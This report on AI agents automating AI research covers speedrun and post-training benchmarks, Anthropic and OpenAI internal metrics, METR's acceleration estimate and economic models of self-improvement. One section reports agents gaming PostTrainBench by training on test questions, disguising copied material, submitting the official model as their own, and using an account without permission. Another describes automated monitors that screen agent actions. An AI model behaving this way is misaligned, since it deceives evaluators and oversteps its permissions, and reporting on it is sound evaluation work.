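No run in the August study produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, which resemble ones already in the literature. They differed mainly in how well they experimented. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of methods after testing a single seed, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful normalization method because of bugs in its own code.

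The stronger models retried ideas that had failed. Opus 5 retried an optimizer setting after the rest of its recipe had changed and set a new record with it. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together, which a simple keep-or-revert loop would miss. One of its late retests saved 31 steps.

Quick scoring helped Kimi K3 correct a plausible mistake in its work on Muon's polynomial. The agent calculated new coefficients that brought all the singular values it tested to within 0.1% of 1, at least in high-precision arithmetic, while the standard coefficients left them between 0.68 and 1.13. In theory, this made the update much cleaner, but the training loss rose slightly, from 3.2868 to 3.2890, and the agent revised its hypothesis.

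A quick score can also make an agent drop a good idea too soon. In another run, Kimi K3 fixed a fault in its version of the SOAP optimizer, cutting the loss from 4.79 to 3.57. Muon's loss was still much lower, at 3.31, so the agent rejected SOAP. But Claude Code's record recipe in May had used SOAP for part of the network. A new method usually starts out badly tuned and competes with one that people have tuned for months, so an agent that judges it on its first few scores will tend to go back to familiar methods. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the speedrun set-up or from a real limit on what the models can do.

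### Why estimates of human progress recovered vary so much

Researchers have used speedruns to test agents since at least 2025. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned past records of the original contest into 19 tasks. In each, an agent received the code of one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. It could also receive hints, ranging from pseudocode to a paper-like description of the improvement. According to *PostTrainBench*, the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speed-up even with hints. Because the hints described the improvement, this result reflects difficulty in implementing ideas more than difficulty in coming up with them.

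Agents scored much lower on a newer test, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench. According to Prime Intellect's summary, they had about 2.7 days on an eight-GPU machine without internet access and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Fable 5, also offline, closed 81.7% of its gap.

The shorter time limit can explain only part of the difference, because Fable 5 had closed 41% of its gap after one day. The choice of models could explain more. In Prime Intellect's study, four of the 18 models closed less than 10% of the gap, and the median was about 25%. If Intology had tested only models of GPT-5.5's ability, a result below 10% would match the August study.

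The task also matters. The optimizer track lets an agent change only a small part of the code, while the original speedrun also rewards new model designs and faster GPU programs, which require other skills. The percentage also depends on which period of human progress the agent is compared with. Suppose contestants quickly cut the steps from 3,290 to 2,800 and then spent five months getting to 2,600. An agent that starts at 3,290 and saves 280 steps has recovered 41% of the total reduction. If the same agent starts at 2,800, where the easy savings are gone, it might save 20 steps and recover 10% of the reduction made in those five months.

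The percentage can be even less informative when agents have internet access. The May agents were told to beat 3,500 steps. From that baseline, Claude Code's 2,930 steps would close (3,500 − 2,930)/(3,500 − 2,990), or 112%, of the gap to the human record, but human contestants had already published many of the methods it used.

### What speedrun records reveal about the pace of research

METR examined the history of the original speedrun in a note from April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times. With help from Claude Code, METR's analyst classified each record by how original the idea was and where it came from.

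Most of the speed-up came from fairly ordinary work. Shallow and moderate contributions, such as adopting a new software library or tuning a setting, together made training about 21 times faster. One contestant gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released library for the attention mechanism. METR also groups the techniques by originality. Those that contestants imported unchanged gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ones gave a 3.0-fold speed-up, and inventions gave a 1.6-fold speed-up. These factors multiply, so inventions account for only about 14% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The agents' failure to invent methods is therefore less of a handicap in this contest than it might seem.

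Inventions can be valuable outside the contest, however. Developers later used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are far larger than the speedrun's model. Many of the other tricks may help only at small scale. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions, perhaps because contestants had run out of techniques to import.

By April, the official history credited four records to AI agents, each jointly with a human. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. This is only weak evidence that agents are less original than people, because if a third of recent records are inventions, four records chosen at random would include none about 20% of the time. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months without any human noticing. It isn't clear how closely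 people directed these agents, how much computing the agents used, or how many of their attempts failed.

The pace of the contest is also a poor guide to the pace of AI research. Its 31-fold speed-up over 22 months amounts to about 6.5-fold a year, while two analyses cited by METR put the yearly gain in computing efficiency since the original GPT-2 in 2019 at only 1.6 to 1.7 times. The contest moved faster partly because its early entrants were catching up with existing techniques. METR adds that the relevant ideas may have been in the models' training data, and that pretraining is only one part of AI research.

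METR still considers the contest a good test for agents, because its long history gives a rough idea of how much human effort each improvement took. Someone could start an agent from one of the records and compare its progress with what people achieved from there. Starting from the latest record would also prevent the agent from copying later answers from its training data, though it might still know the relevant research papers.

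### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* tests a more practical job. An agent gets a base model, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. It has to find or write the training data, choose a method and write all the code from scratch. The benchmark has 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven tests.

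In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, to write Python functions. The agent downloaded more than 200,000 examples and added a filter to remove copies of the test problems. It then started a training run that would have taken almost 15 hours, but the run timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached a score of 28.7%, then used the remaining time for a longer run and finished at 37.3%. The base model had scored zero in the agent's first check. The attempt cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model, plus up to about $30 for the GPU.

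For comparison, the benchmark uses the official post-trained versions of the same base models, which their developers trained for general use. The overall score gives more weight to tests on which the official versions improved less. For each test *i*, the weight is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score).

The official versions gained 27.5 points in competition maths and 83.5 in function calling (writing a correctly formatted request to another program), so each point in maths counts about three times as much as a point in function calling. This weighting also makes it easy to calculate the average share of the gap that an agent closes. Base models score 7.5% overall and official models 51.1%. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, so it closed (23.2 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5), or 36%, of the gap.

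The results for each test, in percent, are very uneven:

| Test | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official model | Gap closed by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61 |
| School maths | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28 |
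| Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20 |
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9 |

Much of this improvement comes from teaching the model to answer in the right format. In graduate-level science, the base models score only 8.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they often give answers that the scoring program doesn't accept. A model that learned only to pick a letter would close about 60% of that gap.

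Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raises the base models' overall score to 18.1%. The models trained by Opus 4.6 score 5.1 points higher, but function calling alone contributes about 5.5 points to the difference. On the other six tests taken together, ten hours of the agent's work produced slightly worse results than adding examples to the prompt.

Agents beat the official models in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma 3 4B to 89% in function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, and an agent raised SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. These are large gains for ten hours on one GPU, but an agent that trains for a single test can neglect the other abilities a general model needs. The paper also highlights a science test on which an agent's model scored 33% and the official model 31%. That test has 448 questions, so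 each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Scores have risen since March. In the ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scores 27.9%, closing about 47% of the gap between the base models and their official versions. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing 79% of the gap to the official version's 44.8%. But Qwen3-4B is an unusually easy case. The base model had already scored 31.7% in the March paper when given examples in the prompt. The versions trained by Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored lower than that, at 30.8% and 30.3%.

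Results in *TrainExplorer* were still uneven across tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official model in function calling, 93.5% to 84%, but trailed it in creative writing, 13.6% to 49.2%. Kimi K3 beat the official model in health advice but scored zero in function calling.

A PostTrainBench score also depends on the software around the model. In the March results, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool and 7.7% with an open-source one. Later systems raise scores by organising the agent's work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* describes one such system, DataMaster, which keeps a tree of the datasets an agent has tried and a memory of what the agent learned from them.

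### Rule-breaking in PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench lets agents look at the test questions but forbids training on them or submitting somebody else's model. After each run, another language model checks the agent's code for violations. If it finds one, the run gets the base model's score.

*PostTrainBench* records 23 cases of suspected contamination, meaning test material in the training data, among the agents added in a later round of testing. Some agents trained directly on the test. Others wrote test questions into data they described as synthetic, or studied which questions the model got wrong and produced training examples to match. One agent disguised the copied material with superficial changes. Separately, Kimi K2.5 gave up on its own training and submitted the official model instead.

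Some violations look more like forgetting than deceit. After about two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with the OpenAI account provided for scoring. At around seven hours, after several failed attempts, it used the account to do so. The restriction was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. The same agent often trained on the function-calling test because the website that hosts the test labels the file as training data. This may have inflated its 89% score with Gemma, although the scoring rules were meant to exclude such runs.

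Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Eight of those flags came from its 12 attempts at the Python test, so two-thirds of the runs averaged into its Python score should have received only the base model's score. More capable agents may be better at finding ways to cheat, as the paper suggests, but its results are mixed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. The checking model can also flag a run wrongly or miss cheating, and subtle copying is the hardest to catch.

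The contract company could prevent the simplest violations by hiding the clauses that the lawyer will use to judge the model, so that the agent can't train on them. The agent could still use an account without permission or submit someone else's model, so the company would also have to restrict what the agent can reach and record what it does.

### Choosing an approach and judging the result

Most recent agents can carry out a training plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* examines 1,338 attempts at post-training, averaging 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations each. The agents completed the whole process and improved on the base model on every benchmark. In one attempt at school maths, Claude Code trained four versions of a model in four hours and raised the score from 10% to 65%. It then kept adjusting the learning rate, the data and the number of passes. The paper concludes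 that execution is not the main constraint and that improving it would now add little.

*PostTrainBench* suggests that agents may be limited by the narrow range of training methods they try. Every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with examples, although they could use any method. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, always after fine-tuning first. The limit of ten hours on one GPU left little room for reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning may often have been the sensible choice. But many agents stopped well before the time ran out, and most of their repeated attempts changed the data or the settings rather than the method.

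An agent also has to recognise when its work has failed. In *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, Ding and Zhan (2026) test agents in the role of an engineer who takes a customer's data and returns a finished model within a budget, with a human approving the work. They are most concerned with runs in which the training loss falls and every automatic check passes, but the model is no better than before. AutoScientist's medical user had a similar result and noticed it by comparing the loss curves and reading the answers. Ding and Zhan's benchmark scores each of ten stages from the platform's records instead of the agent's report, and human engineers take the same test. Its models have 8 to 70 billion parameters, which makes them larger than PostTrainBench's and closer to what a paying customer would order.

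Research is harder to judge than a customer's model because there may be no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

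Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different approach to it harshly. Still, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer, and writing and running the code didn't settle that. The speedrun doesn't test this judgment, because its agents are given the goal of lowering the step count and can discard a bad idea as soon as they see the loss.

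## What the large laboratories report about their own development

PostTrainBench gives an agent one GPU and ten hours. Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI can use the company's own training code, its records of past experiments and far more computing power, and they help build frontier models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University, describes AI systems as "increasingly integral parts of the research pipeline" at leading AI companies.

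The laboratories don't sell these pipelines. The contract company can rent Claude or GPT-6 Astra, but not the code, data and records that staff and agents use to build the next model. Startups such as Mirendil promise outsiders something similar, so they have to match the laboratories' results. Almost all the published figures come from the laboratories, and most measure the work AI does rather than how fast the models improve.

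### Code written by Claude

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If 80% of that came from Claude, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times what the engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they used to, and one reports having written none for about five months. Anthropic more plausibly attributes the remainder partly to code from Claude that it can't trace and partly to programs that generate code automatically. Claude's true share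 is therefore probably above 80%.

Even an accurate estimate of Claude's share of the code wouldn't show how much time Claude saves. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert that share into a speed-up for engineers. If an engineer spends as long explaining a change and checking the result as she would have spent writing it, Claude can write all the code without saving any time. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

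Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes made its service more reliable but did not save four years of an engineer's time.

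### Running an experiment and choosing one

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

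These speed-ups depend heavily on how slow the starting code is. If it takes 52 minutes to run, Opus 4 cuts that to about 17 minutes, the researcher to 13 minutes, and Mythos Preview to one minute. If the starting code had already been four times faster, Mythos Preview could have produced the same finished program and scored a speed-up of only 13 times instead of 52. Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real-world training speed-up, and considers the comparison between models, or with a person, more informative. By that comparison, the progress in less than a year is very large.

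Anthropic chose the goal and the measure for this test, as Prime Intellect did for the speedrun. To study Claude's judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

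The selection favours Claude, because these were all moments when the researcher could have done better. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, Claude's suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. How often Claude would do better over a whole project depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they go wrong in one decision out of ten, Claude would have the better suggestion 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24%, of the time. Its suggestions could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can recognise the good ones.

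### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes the R&D Automation Index, a broader measure of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

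Anthropic built the index from internal records of its work, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. An AL4 task resembles the work of a directed agent in a commercial product, since a person still sets the goal.

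The index can rise much faster than the amount of work Claude does, because it counts the tasks in which Claude's share passes a threshold. In an invented example with 100 equally large tasks, Claude counts as leading a task once it does 75% of it. In February it does 70% of every task, so the index is zero. By August it does 80% of each of 26 tasks and still 70% of each of the others. The index has gone from 0% to 26%, but Claude's share of all the work has risen only from 70% to 72.6%. The true change at Anthropic may be much larger, but readers can't work out its size from the index alone.

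Claude, as the rater, may also score its own family of models too favorably, and it can judge only what people wrote down. A message reporting that Claude fixed a crashed training run might leave out the two hours an engineer spent narrowing down the cause. If the bias stayed the same from February to August, it would distort the level more than the growth. But employees may also have become more willing to credit Claude over that period, which would exaggerate the growth.

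At Anthropic, AI systems do most of the step-by-step supervision of AI agents, though engineers also see the results of the tasks they assign. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 that month. Another system checks the agents' work afterwards. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

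### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced the deadlines for both goals in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

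OpenAI itself judged that it had met the goal. It reports that over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with its definition of the intern, which allows for human direction, and some of the interventions may have been trivial. But the figure excludes failed tasks. As a hypothetical example, if agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks and people intervened in half of those, the agents completed 35% without help. These tasks are also shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition.

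By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours adjusting a learning rate to no effect, as Codex could do in the speedrun, counts as much as one that finds a serious bug in the same time.

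The cost figures are better evidence that researchers find agents useful. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those in the top tenth use more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is at least $150,000 a year for the median researcher and $1.75 million for each researcher in the top tenth. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower, but the chips running these agents could otherwise run experiments or serve paying customers. Researchers have also asked colleagues for less help. Attendance fell at the office hours several teams held for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

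High-level planning makes up only a tiny fraction of the text the agents produce. This is weak evidence about their part in planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code to carry one out takes thousands of lines. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system is more informative.

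### Why faster tasks may not mean faster progress

If agents speed up a fraction *f* of a project by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a project that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Consider a 20-day project with 8 days of coding, 2 days of choosing ideas and judging results, and 10 days of waiting for training runs. If agents do all the coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.8 + 2 + 10 = 12.8 days, so it is only 1.56 times faster even though AI writes 100% of the code. Making the agents another ten times faster raises the speedup only to 1.66. If reviewing the agents' code takes two extra days, the original speedup drops to 1.35. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck in its own work.

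The calculation can also underestimate the benefit. A researcher who is waiting for one training run can use agents to prepare three others, and an agent that predicts which experiments will fail saves the time spent waiting for them. Running more projects requires more chips, though. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but adds that its computing power has also grown significantly since 2025, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

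Anthropic's figures differ by as much as one would expect:

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Speed-up on the training-code test | About 3, May 2025 | About 52, April 2026 |
| Work led by Claude | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
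| Researchers' estimates of their own productivity, relative to having no AI | 4, March 2026 | About 12, autumn 2026 |
| Growth of the capability index, relative to the rate before October 2025 | 1 | 1.9, October 2026 |

The productivity estimates are the least reliable of these. In March, the median guess among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output, which Anthropic itself thought somewhat too high. The later figure comes from informal polls and interviews with staff who used a more capable internal model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic staff survey and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

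### Has the overall pace doubled?

The last row of the table comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

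METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI currently accounts for about 80% of it. The pace has risen to 1.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to train on. If Anthropic has simply become better at training for such tasks, the index would overstate its progress on messier work.

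Counting unreleased models noticeably changes the apparent pace of progress. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. The newsletter writer thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Outsiders could therefore have carefully studied every public benchmark and still missed the acceleration.

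Anthropic has been slower to declare a doubling. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it responds to dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the document that accompanied Opus 5.5 in September. In early November, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which implies it didn't think it had already met it.

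Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The evidence doesn't settle this. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below two, and the part attributable to AI is lower, but the interval extends well above two, and Anthropic's expectations also count under the policy. A sustained doubling is also harder to establish than a single fast year, especially when AI contributed less in that year's first months.

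Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, draws a different conclusion from OpenAI's data. He argues that OpenAI's record of real research tasks shows that AI can still automate only short chunks of the work, according to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but doubts that the gains are strong enough to sustain themselves. His later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses newer data from OpenAI and Google. Naam writes that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need, grew far more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts had predicted.

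Naam is right that performance on real work is better evidence than performance on benchmarks. Growth has been slower than forecast, but OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several different lengths. Researchers may also give agents messier tasks as the agents improve, in which case the success rate at a given length would understate the improvement. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has published less about real tasks, while METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right if agents are speeding up the many short tasks in AI research but can't yet do the long ones.

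### What outsiders would need

The R&D Automation Index would be the easiest figure to check. An independent group could draw 200 of the rated tasks at random, interview the people who worked on them, and rate the tasks again without seeing Claude's ratings. If the true share were 26%, the margin of error would be about 6 points, small enough to detect serious exaggeration. The group would also need the list Anthropic sampled from to check whether it omits work that agents rarely touch, since such omissions would raise the share.

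To measure how much time agents save, a laboratory could randomly assign research tasks to the newest model or to one from a year earlier, and record the staff time, the computing and the quality of the results. Researchers would probably object less to using an older model than to working without AI. The experiment would measure how much a year's progress in agents helped with those tasks, but not whether the tasks mattered to the next frontier model.

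To judge the overall pace of development, outsiders need the scores and completion dates of unreleased models, and the amount of computing used for both experiments and final training runs. METR saw some of this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, though it applies less to a model's score than to the method that produced it.

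Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. If two of these organisations analysed the same data separately, readers could see whether their conclusions agreed, even if the data stayed secret.

In November, OpenAI published a simpler measure, the improvement in its pretrained models' perplexity over time, and asked other laboratories to do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how useful an agent was. For their results to be comparable, though, the laboratories would all have to test their models on the same text, which none of them had trained on, and adjust for their different tokenizers. The measure also covers only pretraining, so a laboratory could use agents to double the pace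 of its reinforcement learning without changing the published figure.

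## Economic models of whether automated development speeds itself up

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as they used to. That pace could level off once agents have taken over the work they are good at, or it could keep rising, since better models may do better research on their successors. Economists have modeled which conditions lead to each outcome.

### The steps that stay slow

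Amdahl's law gives a first estimate of the overall speedup, which is limited by the work that agents don't speed up. If agents do 60% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole becomes about 2.2 times faster, and even infinitely fast agents would make it only 2.5 times faster.

Some of the remaining work is hard to speed up. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Evaluating the finished model takes more time, particularly when people have to read its answers, and researchers still decide which results to trust. More chips would help, but chip factories and data centres take years to build.

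The automated share can grow, however, and automating the last part of the work adds the most speed. If agents stay ten times faster, raising their share from 60% to 80% increases the overall speed-up from 2.2 to 3.6 times, and raising it to 100% increases the speed-up to 10 times. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research with only a modest effect on its pace, then speed up sharply as it automates the rest.

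### How improvement can feed on itself

Amdahl's law describes a single project. To follow the effects over many generations of models, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and let *R* be research effort. Then

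growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only 52%, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling efficiency cuts the pace by 29% unless research effort rises too.

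If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, each doubling of efficiency lets those chips run twice as many equally capable AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it rises only if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 7% (a factor of 2^0.1). With β at 0.8, each doubling lowers it by 13% (a factor of 2^(−0.2)). Models would still improve in the second case, but each doubling would take longer than the one before.

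In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, which is a reason to expect a high β in AI too. But a more efficient AI model, unlike a better variety of wheat, can add to the workforce that improves it.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and eight other economists apply this model to AI development as it is now, when people still do part of the work. They follow a loop in which better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort improves the software. For each link, they ask by what percentage a 1% increase in one quantity raises the next. If the product of these percentages is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the laboratory adds no staff or chips.

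Two of the three numbers have rough estimates. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return to research (λ/β) of about 1. Multiplying efficiency by *e*, or about 2.7, raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. The third number, how much each of those points adds to research effort, is missing. The loop sustains itself if each point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

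Cunningham and colleagues then estimate what the answer has been so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff guessed in the spring of 2026, the gain per point is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

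The 9% gives a product of about 0.56, so doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by 48% instead of 100%. In the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, growth would then slow by 11% with each doubling, whereas it would speed up by 7% if AI did all the research. This is compatible with METR's finding of a faster pace at Anthropic, because a laboratory can get one large boost from adopting agents without getting another from each later improvement.

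The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, which imply quite different thresholds if research effort triples each year:

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | 18% |
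| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of model development | 13% |
| 10 times | All of model development | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. If both grew tenfold, the return to research would again be 1 and the threshold 15%.

The 9% could be too high, because researchers' time is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity multiplies the total by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is about 3% per point.

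It could also be too low for the newest models, since it averages over more than a year in which agents improved a lot. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain at about 12, using a more capable internal model than the one they had rated in March. Taken at face value, that further threefold gain would exceed the 15% threshold if the new model scored less than about 7 points above the old one. Informal polls are too weak to establish this, but they show why a past average is a poor guide to whether the loop is about to cross the threshold. Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call their calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and write that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

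Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stop. If a GPU program already uses half the chip's capacity, agents can at most double its speed. Agents are best at work with quick, clear scores, and they may exhaust the gains there while slower problems, such as finding a better model design, limit overall progress. When METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to estimate agents' expenditure horizon, progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. That curve comes from a single run, and Claude Fable 5 later kept making progress for more than a week in Prime Intellect's study, though much more slowly after the first day.

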